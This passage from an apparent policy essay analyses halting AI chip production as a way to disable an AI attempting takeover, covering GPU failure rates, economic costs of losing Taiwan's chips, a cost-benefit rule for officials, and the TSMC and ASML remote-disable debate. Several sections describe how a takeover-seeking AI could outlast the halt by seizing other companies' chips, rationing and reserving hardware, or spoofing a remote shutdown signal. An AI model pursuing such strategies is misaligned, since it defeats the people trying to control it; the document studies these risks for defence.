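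Stopping deliveries too would prevent most of this growth, because the only chips left to add would be those already at data centres but not yet running. But it would require finding warehouses and shipments in many countries, some of which might not cooperate.

### How often chips fail

The best long record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) covers 19,319 GPUs and two kinds of failure: memory errors that the GPU could not correct, and GPUs that lost contact with the rest of the computer. There were 1,127 failures of one kind and 3,093 of the other. The GPUs had run for more than 100,000 years in total, so at most about four failures occurred per 100 GPUs each year.

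At that rate, most GPUs would last longer than the five to seven years Heninger allows. But Titan's operators had to rework the GPUs three times, twice to fix how they were mounted and once to fix their circuit boards. An AI without technicians or spare parts could not have done that. Titan's GPUs also drew only about 235 watts each, while an AI chip today draws around 1,000. Ostrouchov and colleagues found that a GPU's reliability depended strongly on how well the machine removed its heat, so modern chips, which run hotter, might not last as long.

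*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui et al., 2025) covers newer chips but provides limited evidence of how long they last. It examined two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs. Memory errors were about three times as frequent on the H100s as on the A100s, while the H100s' other critical hardware was more reliable. But the study counts errors, and a GPU can have many errors and still work after a restart. The records cover about 1,300 years of GPU use, roughly a hundredth of Titan's total, and two and a half years is too short to show how the chips age. Cui and colleagues projected that, to cope with failures, a large system would need about 5% more GPUs than its work required, which is a small margin for an AI with millions of chips.

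Most discussions of AI chips use a failure rate of 9% a year, which comes from one training run. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. The annual rate is then

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%.

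SpaceDaily credits this figure to Meta, but Meta only reported the interruptions. Tom's Hardware published the 9% as its own extrapolation.

The figure probably overstates how many chips fail permanently. In this kind of training, thousands of GPUs work in step, so a fault in one can stop them all, and it counts as an interruption even if that GPU may work again after a restart or repair. The rate would be about 6% if all 148 faulty GPUs were beyond repair and none of the memory faults were permanent. It would be about 3%, close to the rate on Titan, if half of those GPUs were later returned to service. New electronic equipment also tends to fail more often in its first months, when manufacturing defects appear.

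The 9% rate could be too low over a longer period because parts wear out, and a 54-day record is too short to measure how many H100s will fail in their fifth year. The rate might fall after the first few months and rise again later, in which case a halt would do little for years and then become much more effective.

### The claim of one to three years

A much shorter chip lifetime would make a supply halt far more powerful. In 2024, Tom's Hardware reported that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years when busy 60–70% of the time. The estimate came from an unnamed person described as a principal generative AI architect at Google, quoted by an investor who posts on social media as Tech Fund. Other websites have since repeated it many times, which makes it look better supported than it is.

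The Google engineer's anonymous estimate of chip lifespan came without failure records or a definition of the end of a chip's life, so it might include chips that still worked when their owner replaced them. Still, an engineer at Google would be well placed to know how often chips fail, and heavy use does strain them. Gil Luria, a financial analyst, told AFP that AI processors fail more often than older ones and run so hot that some burn out.

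The estimate also fits poorly with the chips that large data centres were still using. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known GPU clusters ran mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Hopper chips first shipped in late 2022. If most of them had failed within one or two years, owners would already have had to replace a large part of these clusters. This evidence makes a typical lifetime of one year very unlikely, but it does not rule out three years, because some broken chips have surely been replaced and many of the rest were bought only recently.

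### Old chips that still work

Many published chip lifetimes refer to economic life, which is how long a chip is worth running when its owner can buy a better one. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that an H100 becomes nearly worthless, even if it still works perfectly, once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its work.

Investors argue about economic life because it affects the profits of AI companies. Michael Burry, an investor, and Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy researcher at Princeton, think two or three years is realistic, while Nvidia defends four to six years. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years for Nvidia's chips. None of these estimates predicts when an AI's chips will stop working.

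Epoch AI measured how long chips stay useful for the most demanding work by looking at when developers released the last very large model trained on each type of chip. For Nvidia's V100 and later designs, the median was 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Only five designs were old enough to include. The dates also depend on when better chips came out, and a supply halt would prevent that, so developers would probably keep using existing designs for much longer.

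The price of computing power would rise for the same reason. Chips about to be scrapped would become valuable, and most working chips would stay in service. An AI trying to survive would find even a very inefficient chip worth running if it had electricity to spare. A halt would therefore extend the chips' economic life nearly to their physical life, and only their physical life matters for how fast the AI would weaken.

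### How the stock would shrink

Suppose that production and deliveries stop completely and that a fixed share of the working chips fails each year. Then

share still working = (1 − annual failure rate)^years.

If 9% of the chips failed each year, half would still work after about seven years. At 4%, the highest rate that Titan's record suggests, the halfway point would come after about 17 years, though nobody has run a modern AI chip for nearly that long.

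A fixed lifetime produces a very different pattern. If every chip died at exactly three years old, the share lost would depend on how many chips were close to that age when the halt began. For a stock that had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the share lost after t years, up to three, would be

share lost = (2.5^(t − 3) − 2.5^(−3)) ÷ (1 − 2.5^(−3)).

About 10% of the computing power would be gone after one year, 36% after two, and all of it after three. The losses start slowly because few of the chips are old.

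The table compares these cases with a fixed lifetime of six years. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because real chips do not fail at a constant rate or all at the same age.

| Years after the halt | 4% fail each year | 9% fail each year | Every chip lasts 3 years | Every chip lasts 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 91% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% | 64% | 98% |
| 3 | 88% | 75% | 0% | 94% |
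| 5 | 82% | 62% | 0% | 60% |
| 7 | 75% | 52% | 0% | 0% |

All four cases leave an AI with at least 90% of its computing power after one year. Even with a three-year chip lifetime, the longest the anonymous source allows, the AI would not lose half of its computing power until some time in the third year. Whichever lifetime is right, an emergency plan that has to work within months cannot rely on chips wearing out.

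Chips already on their way would delay the decline further. If an AI's computing power first grew by half because governments had stopped only the fabs, losses of 9% a year would then take about four years to bring it back to its level on the day of the halt. If the chips were installed quickly and computing power grew by 28%, this would take about two and a half years.

The calculation also assumes that nobody makes any more AI chips. At recent growth rates, a year's chip sales at the current pace add about 92% to the existing stock (the natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92), so one-tenth of current production would replace about 9% of the stock each year. A halt that missed a tenth of the world's production would stop most of the growth but would not shrink the stock if the remaining chips went to the AI. Huawei made about 6% of AI chips by number in 2025, and a smaller share by computing power.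 Even if Huawei never expanded, its chips could slow the decline considerably.

### Repairs, spare parts and lighter use

If nobody can replace a failed part in a server, the server's working chips may become less useful to an AI. Many H100 servers contain eight GPUs. If 9% of GPUs fail at random in a year, 47% of these servers (0.91^8) would still have all eight working. Nvidia's more recent systems often put 72 GPUs in one rack, and at the same failure rate only about one rack in a thousand would still have all 72 working after a year.

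The other racks could still be useful. Software can often work around a dead chip, especially when the remaining chips are running separate copies of a model and do not have to stay synchronized. In Meta's training run, software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed much work by people. But Meta also had staff to repair or replace the faulty machines. Without such staff, broken machines would accumulate, and large training runs would probably suffer first.

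A few technicians could recover much of this loss by moving working GPUs from damaged servers into others, which would keep nearly all the working chips usable. If they stripped one-tenth of the servers for parts, they could supply the rest with replacements for about a year at a 9% failure rate. Withholding technicians would therefore have a larger effect in the first year or two than withholding spare chips, if people could keep it up. The robots that companies are developing for data centres might eventually do the technicians' job.

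Hardware other than GPUs, such as network switches and cables, caused roughly a fifth of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's run. Data centres also need power supplies, pumps and fans, and a cooling failure can stop a whole room of working chips. A halt that covered these parts might weaken an AI considerably faster than the table suggests. But it would be much harder to organize, because many companies in many countries make pumps and cables, and none of them is a bottleneck like TSMC or ASML.

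An AI that expected a long shortage could make its chips last longer by using them less. Titan's record suggests that cooler chips are more reliable, so running them below full power would probably help. The AI could also keep some in reserve. If it ran half its chips and the stored half did not fail, the reserve could replace losses of 9% a year for about 11 years. Running all the chips would provide more computing power at first, but that power would fall by half in about seven years.

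Old chips are also good enough for a lot of work. Epoch AI says chips remain in wide use after developers stop training their largest models on them, and a project called DumpsterCluster runs large models on old hardware. The AI would lose speed and efficiency, but every old chip that can still run a capable model would let it do more work. Better software could also offset chip failures. Scher and colleagues cite research in which the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level fell by two-thirds a year. If that rate continued, one year of software progress would make up for more than 11 years of chips failing at 9% a year.

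### Stopping growth

A supply halt works best against an AI that needs far more computing power than now exists. Suppose an AI needed ten times the present stock to manage without people. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the world would have that much in about two and a half years. If governments stopped chip production and deliveries, the AI could never manage without people on existing hardware unless its software became much more efficient.

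But an AI that started inside one company could expand a lot by using other people's chips. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 2.2 million), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. Together these five developers used about 6 million of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents that were running.

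An AI with OpenAI's share could therefore have increased its computing power about ninefold by renting or taking over the rest, without any new chips. OpenAI's own computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so this would equal around 19 months of growth at that pace. Most of those chips had other users, and the AI would have had to outbid them or take control of many separate data centres. But a halt in supply would not prevent this, so to hold back an AI that was spreading, people would also have to stop it from getting access to existing chips.

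### Disabling an AI that already has enough

A halt looks much weaker as a way to disable an AI that can already carry out its plans. How long such an AI could keep going depends mostly on how much computing power it has to spare:

years until the shortage matters = ln(computing power held ÷ computing power needed) ÷ −ln(1 − annual failure rate).

If an AI controlled all 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, but needed only as many as OpenAI was using, failures at 9% a year would take more than 23 years to cause a shortage. Ageing would probably cause one much sooner, since few of the chips are likely to last that long. If every chip lasted exactly three years, the shortage would arrive shortly before the end of the third year, because most of the chips are fairly new.

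An AI with only OpenAI's share of computing power would have less to spare, but it might not need all of it. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and serving customers. An AI that stopped serving customers could therefore lose half its chips before it had to cut back on research, which would take about seven years at a loss of 9% a year. Epoch AI calculates that 1 million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, so even a much smaller stock could support a lot of dangerous work.

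A supply halt would cause early trouble only for an AI that needed nearly all its chips and could not get others. Even that AI, losing 9% of its chips a year, would lose less than 1% in the first month. To stop the AI within weeks, people would have to cut off its power or its access to the data centres.

These slow losses also make it less certain that destroying the fabs would leave an AI without working chips. At an annual failure rate of 9%, between 62% and 75% of the chips would still work when a replacement fab reached full output three to five years later. If chips lasted only three years, all those in use would have failed by then, and an AI that had not stored any would have nothing to run on. Which outcome occurs depends on how AI chips age after their third year, and most of the world's AI chips are less than two years old.

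## What a supply halt would cost people

AI chips wear out slowly, so a supply halt might have to last years to disable an AI that already had enough of them, while the harm to people would begin immediately. The closest estimates of that harm come from economists who study what the world would lose if China attacked or blockaded Taiwan. Most of these estimates also include losses from sanctions, blocked shipping, and other effects of a conflict that a halt need not cause.

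### Losing Taiwan's chips

Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, and a year-long Chinese blockade of the island. The war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, partly because it would end trade between the two countries, disrupt ports across East Asia and severely shock financial markets. In the blockade, the world would still lose all of Taiwan's chips, but the other shocks would be much smaller. The blockade is the better guide to a supply halt because Bloomberg Economics attributes most of its cost to the missing chips.

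Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that process data, and 31% of less advanced ones. In the model, factories cut their output roughly in line with the chips they lose, by 60% for advanced electronics such as smartphones and by 30% for cars and home electronics. Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of world output, so cuts of this size would remove 1.6–3.2% of it. Their suppliers would lose business too, so the missing chips alone would probably cost 2–5% of world output in a year.

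| Source | What the estimate covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | War, first year | World output −9.6%, US −6.6%, China −11% |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade, first year | World output −5.3%, US −3.2%, China −8.9% |
| Vision of Humanity | Blockade, first year | World output −2.8%, China −7% |
| Mickle | Loss of Taiwan's chips only | US output −11%, China −16% |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade, chip-using companies | Up to $1.6 trillion of yearly revenue |
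| ITIF | Disruption of US chip trade with Taiwan | Logic chip prices +59% for US producers |

Only one of these reports estimates how losing chips alone would affect whole economies, and it is confidential. In 2022, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, hired the consulting firm McKinsey to work out what would happen if companies could not get chips from Taiwan. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* reports the findings. McKinsey's estimate of the American loss is more than three times Bloomberg Economics' estimate for a blockade, even though a blockade would also disrupt other trade. The gap is hard to explain because outsiders cannot check McKinsey's assumptions.

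At the low end, the Institute for Economics and Peace expects a blockade to cost $2.7 trillion, including $1.6 trillion for China and Taiwan, according to figures on its Vision of Humanity site. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* adds up the revenue that chip-using companies might lose, rather than lost output. It assumes that each industry loses revenue in proportion to the share of its chips that TSMC makes. Revenue overstates lost output because it includes the value of parts bought from other companies, but Rhodium Group also leaves out the damage to businesses that depend on the chip-using companies' products.

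### Why a cheap part can stop a factory

The price estimate comes from economists at the US International Trade Commission. According to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, they also found that American fabs could raise their output by 5% at most. A 59% price increase sounds bearable, because chips are a small part of what most products cost. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, gives the standard relationship, which for small changes is roughly

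rise in the product's cost = chip's share of that cost × rise in the chip's price.

If chips made up 2% of the cost of a car, a 59% increase in their price would make the car only about 1.2% more expensive to build. But if the carmaker could not get the chips at any price, it could not finish the car.

*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) makes the same point about basic chips that normally sell for a few cents each. Most economic models let the economy adjust until somebody makes more of the missing chip at a higher price. But building that capacity takes years, and a factory may have only weeks of stock. Switching to another chip is also slow, because companies have to change their software and recertify the product, as Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) explains.

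For the first year of a halt, it is therefore more realistic to assume that output falls in line with chip supply than to use a model based on prices. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Manufacturers might save their chips for their most valuable products, which would reduce the loss. The loss would be larger if every chip-using industry stopped completely because each product lacked at least one essential chip. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost over 15% of world output in that case.

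### What past shortages did

A typical car contains up to 1,400 chips, and in 2021 carmakers could not get enough of them. In January, the consulting firm AlixPartners forecast that the shortage would cost the industry $61 billion in revenue that year. By May it had raised the figure to $110 billion (Irwin, *Semiconductor Shortage to Cost Automakers $110B in 2021*, 2021). By September it expected the industry to lose $210 billion and 7.7 million vehicles (AlixPartners, *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion*, 2021). Car production fell by about 13% in Europe, nearly 20% in Germany and over 25% in Italy.

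The lost revenue was only about 0.2% of world output, so the shortage was far milder than losing Taiwan's chips would be. But experts who followed the industry closely more than tripled their forecast in eight months, which is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of a much larger shortage.

Accidents at individual fabs do less harm when other fabs have spare capacity. In 2021, a fab fire, a drought in Taiwan and the Texas storm that caused the blackout at Samsung's plant there hurt carmakers because chips were already scarce. Mark Wakefield of AlixPartners said these events would normally have been "just bumps in the road" for carmakers. A magnitude 7.6 earthquake in Taiwan in 1999 cost $10 billion across the whole economy, according to Jones and Krulikowski (2024), in *Taiwan*. None of these events shows what would happen if most of the leading fabs stopped at once and no others could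 replace their output.

The memory shortage of 2026 is a better test because it has affected the whole world and AI caused it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron moved production from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. By the second quarter, phone makers were paying nearly 300% more for memory than a year earlier, according to IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026). *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smartphone shipments in the third quarter fell 20% from a year earlier, to their lowest for that quarter since 2012. PC shipments also fell by 20%, but Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* (2026) attributes part of that fall to companies that had stocked up earlier in the year.

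The memory shortage has hurt poorer buyers most. Memory accounts for about 43% of the cost of parts in phones that sell for under $200, so their makers cannot easily absorb the price increase. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) forecast that shipments to the Middle East and Africa would fall by 20.6% this year, about twice as much as in China. They expected phones under $100, a market of 171 million devices, to become permanently uneconomical. Apple and Samsung, which sell more expensive phones, have gained market share. Wang (2026) reports in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* that prices will probably keep rising through 2027, but Acer's chief executive expects PCs to become cheaper in the second half of that year.

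The American economy grew quickly even in the quarter when phone and PC shipments fell by a fifth. People can put off buying a phone or computer, and the research firm Gartner expects consumers to keep their PCs about 20% longer by the end of 2026. A supply halt would be harder to live with if it also stopped production of cars and industrial machines. It would end the AI investment that has been growing throughout the memory shortage.

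### Halting AI chips or halting every fab

A halt limited to AI chips, their memory and their packaging would not disrupt most other production. It might even help people who want a new phone. The Indian Express' *More expensive phones, PCs* explains that memory makers switched to AI products because they earn much more from them. If nobody could sell high-bandwidth memory, these companies would have good reason to switch back. TSMC could also use some of its AI capacity to make phone and computer processors, although the change would take months and customers might not want that many more processors.

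Governments could enforce this kind of halt at the packaging plants without closing the fabs that print the wafers. Stopping packaging in Taiwan would also hold up some chips made elsewhere. Nvidia's first AI chip made in Arizona, for example, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to Mickle. But unless inspectors were already in the plants that stayed open, governments would have to trust the chipmakers, and an AI might have influenced some of them.

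Closing every leading fab would remove that doubt but cost far more. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that without Taiwan's production, Apple could lose over 90% of its iPhone sales, and worldwide smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80% once shops had sold their stock. PC makers would lose only 30–40% of their revenue, because Intel could keep supplying processors. If a halt also closed Intel's and Samsung's leading fabs, PC makers would lose that supply.

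A supply halt would disrupt car production less if older fabs stayed open. Battery-electric cars rely mainly on older types of chip, which companies outside Taiwan can replace more easily, though automated driving needs advanced ones. Closing all fabs would also halt production of these older chips, and therefore of almost everything that contains electronics. Closing the older fabs would do little extra harm to an AI, since they cannot make leading AI chips.

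Krueger's claim that consumers would lose little except AI is reasonable for a targeted halt but wrong for a sudden closure of the leading fabs. He may be right that people could live comfortably with phones from ten years ago. But nobody makes those phones in large numbers any more, and phone designs and suppliers have since changed. Companies would need years to redesign their products for older fabs, which already have other customers. Until then, people would have to make do with the devices they owned.

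### AI spending and share prices

Even a targeted halt would hurt people who never use AI, because the industry has become a large part of the American economy. Capital Economics estimates that the biggest data-centre companies will spend about $800 billion in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*. Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth* puts the increase in AI-related investment since early 2020 at about 1.2% of American output, a little less than the comparable increase during the internet boom of the 1990s.

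Economists disagree about how much this spending adds to growth. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) describes estimates that AI accounted for 92%, 39% or none of American growth in 2025. The main dispute is over imports. About three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment, much of it made in Asia. When an American company buys an imported chip, the purchase counts as investment, but statisticians subtract the import, so the chip adds almost nothing to American output.

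American investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But analysts at the Russian firm Euler calculated for the newspaper Kommersant that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from economic growth, which still reached 4.3% in a revised estimate.

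Capital Economics, which takes a middle position, estimates that AI investment adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth, and that a 10% fall in AI spending would reduce growth by about 0.1 points. If the effect grew in proportion, a halt that ended three-quarters of this spending would reduce growth by about 0.75 points. Much of the direct loss would fall on the countries that make the equipment, such as Taiwan, where the semiconductor industry accounts for 13–15% of the economy.

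Americans might lose more through the stock market. Technology companies make up over 35% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026). Hindustan Times' *S&P 500 concentration hits record* reports that Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft alone recently reached a record 21%. In early November, the technology sector had its biggest one-day fall in more than six years, partly because investors feared that Democratic victories in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. A complete halt in AI chip production would be a much bigger shock.

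People spend less when falling share prices make them feel poorer. TSMC's ten largest customers were together worth $14 trillion in February 2026. If their value halved and shareholders cut their spending by three cents for every dollar they lost, consumers would spend $210 billion less in a year. The three cents is only an assumption, but if it is roughly right, lost wealth could harm the American economy about as much as lost investment.

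### How the harm would grow

Share prices would fall within hours of a halt, and manufacturers would start competing for the remaining chips. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade, but McKinsey thought many large American technology companies could keep operating for several months. Both could be right, since companies store different amounts and some would buy up chips that others needed.

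If a halt closed all leading fabs, phone and computer factories would begin to stop production. If older fabs closed too, carmakers and machine makers would follow, and even their suppliers that use no chips would lay off workers. Delivery companies and online shops would feel the shortage later, as their equipment wore out.

A shortage of spare parts would become the most serious problem if the halt continued. Rhodium Group warns that parts for medical devices and telecommunications networks could become scarce, along with farm and mining equipment. Taiwan makes about a third of the basic chips used in cars, tractors, phone masts and pacemakers. According to CSIS's *Silicon Island*, aircraft, munitions and factory equipment also need Taiwan's chips. Power grids depend on electronic controls too, and a utility that could not replace a failed controller might have to run part of its network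 by hand or shut that part down.

Hospitals and power companies need far fewer chips than phone makers do, so governments could protect them by reserving stocks and giving them first claim on whatever older fabs still produced. Governments would have to decide this before phone makers and speculators bought the stocks. The reserve would also have to contain the particular parts that hospitals use, because a chip made for a car cannot simply replace one in a heart monitor.

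Armed forces would face the same difficulty, and a government might be reluctant to halt supply if it thought its rivals had larger chip reserves. A shortage of parts for factory equipment would also make the chip industry harder to restart.

### How sure officials would need to be

A simple rule can show how strong the evidence of a takeover should be before officials accept these costs. They should act if

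p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability that a takeover is under way, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss a halt would avert, and C is the cost of the halt. The lowest probability that justifies acting is then C ÷ (r × L).

The Bloomberg Economics figures imply that the world produces about $110 trillion a year. Suppose a takeover would cost ten years of that output, or $1,100 trillion. The ten-year figure is only an illustration, and many people would consider it absurdly low for a disaster that might kill everyone.

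A one-year halt limited to AI chips might cost about $1 trillion, counting the $800 billion that the biggest companies spend on data centres and a $210 billion fall in consumer spending. This leaves out the AI services people would have gained, but it assumes that workers and factories would sit idle. Losing all of Taiwan's chips for a year would cost about $5.9 trillion, based on the blockade estimate. If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed and the yearly loss fell steadily from $5.9 trillion to zero over four years, the total would be about $11.7 trillion.

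The value of r depends on what the AI still needs and how soon it could make its control permanent. A crude estimate of r is the share of computing power that the halt would take from the AI before then. An AI that needed to keep growing for another year would lose about 60% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. An AI that could manage with its existing chips would lose about 9% in a year, or less than 1% in a month.

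| Type of halt | AI needs a year of growth (r = 0.6) | AI has enough chips, takeover takes a year (r = 0.09) | AI has enough chips, takeover takes a month (r = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips only, one year | 0.15% | 1% | 9% |
| All of Taiwan's chips, one year | 0.9% | 6% | 54% |
| Taiwan's fabs destroyed | 1.8% | 12% | never justified |

The percentages are the lowest probability of a takeover that would justify each halt. If the AI needed another year of growth, even a small suspicion would justify a targeted halt. If it needed only a month and already had enough chips, officials would have to be more than half sure of a takeover to justify stopping all of Taiwan's production, and destroying the fabs would do more harm than it could prevent even if they were certain. These values of r probably make a halt look more effective than it would be against an AI with spare chips, which could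 lose 9% of its chips without changing its plans.

Stopping all of Taiwan's chips costs about six times as much as stopping AI chips alone, so it would be worth the extra cost only if it averted about six times as much of the loss from an AI takeover. That could happen if many AI chips still got through a targeted halt, but not if inspectors could enforce it.

Being able to reverse a halt lowers C, because a false alarm then costs much less. If officials could find out within four weeks whether the alarm was real, the expected cost would be

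C = p × cost of a full year + (1 − p) × cost of four weeks.

At a 10% probability of a takeover, reversibly stopping all of Taiwan's chip production would have an expected cost of about $1 trillion, less than a tenth of the cost of destroying the fabs. Restarting would add some weeks of lost production, which would raise the cost, while existing stocks of chips would lower it. Destruction may also be unnecessary for a longer halt. CFR's *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that the United States could make Taiwan's fabs unusable by withholding equipment and technical support. That would take effect more slowly than an order to stop, but it would leave the buildings and machines in place.

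The rule compares a halt only with doing nothing. Cutting the power to data centres might prevent much more of the loss while doing similar harm. If so, officials should do that first, even if a halt also passed the rule. Under Vermeer's test, they would also have to count any harm to people's ability to fight the AI.

The most disputed number is L. Some people expect a takeover to kill everyone, while others think people might live on under an AI's control, perhaps even in comfort. Governments often put a price on deaths based on what people will pay to avoid small risks, but nobody has shown that this method makes sense for the death of everyone at once. Philosophers also disagree about whether to count people who would otherwise have been born. If they count, L could be thousands or millions of times larger than in this example, and even a slight suspicion of a takeover would seem to justify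 almost any halt.

A very large L does not settle the matter, however, because a halt could cause a catastrophe of its own. Suppose that it raised the probability of an equally terrible war by q. Officials should then act only if

(p × r − q) × L > C.

If the probability of a takeover is 5% and r is 0.09, the halt would avert 0.45% of L. If the halt also raised the probability of such a war by half a percentage point, it would do more harm than good, however large L was.

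## Who would have to agree, and what the plans for Taiwan's fabs show

A supply halt would be more likely to start a war if some governments saw it as an attack, so it matters who agrees to it and on what evidence. The closest real case is Taiwan. Since 2021, strategists and officials have argued about whether it should threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invades.

### A threat to destroy TSMC

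*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), published in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan deter a Chinese invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants. The United States would plan to evacuate the engineers who run them. If China invaded anyway, it would win the island but lose its most important chip supplier in the middle of a war. McKinney and Harris looked for a new deterrent because they thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought for it.

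Their precedent is Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany. Such a threat is hard to make believable. Once an invasion had begun, Taiwan's leaders might not want to ruin their own economy, and China might count on that. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would act as soon as someone had confirmed an invasion. They admitted the economic cost would be great, but thought a war between the United States and China would cost far more.

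Eric Chan of the US Air Force replied that losing chips would matter little to China compared with the other losses from a war. In *Broken Nest*, a podcast about the article, Cliff (2022) mostly agrees. A war would probably stop China's exports to the United States and Japan anyway, and those alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5% of its economy. Cliff also says China's leaders want Taiwan for reasons of national pride and their own survival in power, which nobody can weigh against the value of chips. He still thinks anything that increases China's losses from an invasion helps a little.

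CFR also points out that China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made semiconductors there and argues that talk of destroying the fabs makes Taiwanese people trust the United States less.

The proposal has interested people who worry about AI because whoever holds TSMC's fabs could make the chips for very powerful systems. Yadav and Reason, who studied Taiwan's options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, judge the credibility of the threat "limited and intractable". They think the United States might have less reason to rescue Taiwan once the fabs were gone, and that American advice to destroy them might look like a sign that no rescue would come. They consider disabling the machines a more believable last resort than demolishing the plants. They doubt that Taiwan could evacuate the right engineers in time, or that other countries would keep up sanctions for long.

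### How Beijing and Taipei reacted

According to McKinney's *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024), China's Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page rebuttal of *Broken Nest* within weeks of its publication. In early 2023, Chinese state media accused the Biden administration of having a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and the foreign minister, Qin Gang, repeated the accusation. McKinney complains that such accounts almost always left out the Chinese invasion that would have to come first. They also presented a threat that Taiwan's own leaders would make as an American plot to blow up TSMC.

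Some prominent Americans made the plot easier to believe. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, favoured destroying the fabs and compared this to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany. In February 2024, Elbridge Colby, whom Donald Trump later chose to run Pentagon policy, called disabling or destroying TSMC "table stakes" if China was taking over Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors 'destroying TSMC' fabs if China invades Taiwan*, Colby did not want to leave this to the Taiwanese. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, strongly disagreed because she expected the loss of TSMC to cost the world $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney answers that an invasion would do enormous damage anyway.

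Chiu Kuo-cheng, then Taiwan's defence minister, said in 2023 that Taiwan would not tolerate an American attempt to destroy TSMC. Chen Ming-tong, who led the National Security Bureau, had already suggested that nobody needed to destroy the company, because China would get no chips from it even if it seized it.

Taiwan's government, which controls most AI chip production, rejected the idea of destroying the fabs even against an enemy it had feared for decades. It is therefore hard to imagine Taiwan agreeing to destroy them over a suspected AI takeover. The rejection is weaker evidence that Taiwan would refuse a temporary order to stop work.

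### Disabling the machines from a distance

A remote switch would fall between those two. In May 2024, Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported, citing anonymous sources, that both companies had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two of the sources said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

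McKinney saw this as a better version of his idea. A switch could stop many machines almost at once, with less risk of an accident. It would also make the threat more credible, because the decision would no longer rest only with Taiwanese leaders, who might hesitate to hurt their own industry. McKinney writes that the Dutch government has practised using the switch, but Bloomberg reported only that the government had simulated an invasion. McKinney thinks the switch improves deterrence only slightly, and warns that the signal might not arrive if China had cut Taiwan's communications.

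Neither company appears to have confirmed or denied the report since, but a dispute in 2026 revealed more about how closely ASML monitors its machines. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suspected that an ASML machine had reached China. ASML replied with a document that, according to Jacobs in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, listed 314 EUV machines in use and 26 it had retired, none of them in China. The document also claimed that ASML automatically detects when a machine loses its connection or behaves abnormally. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* adds that only ASML can move the machines.

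All this is evidence of remote monitoring, not remote disabling. A permanent connection to its maker probably makes a machine easier to disable, so Bloomberg's report is plausible. But ASML was defending itself against a serious accusation and had good reason to stress how much control it has.

If the switch exists, it might be the quickest way to stop leading fabs in several countries at once, and ASML's engineers could presumably undo the shutdown. But it would let a Dutch company halt factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, whose governments might never have agreed to that. McKinney's worry about communications would also be more serious, because an AI that was good at hacking might block the signal or send a false one to turn the machines back on.

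### Why an AI takeover is a harder case

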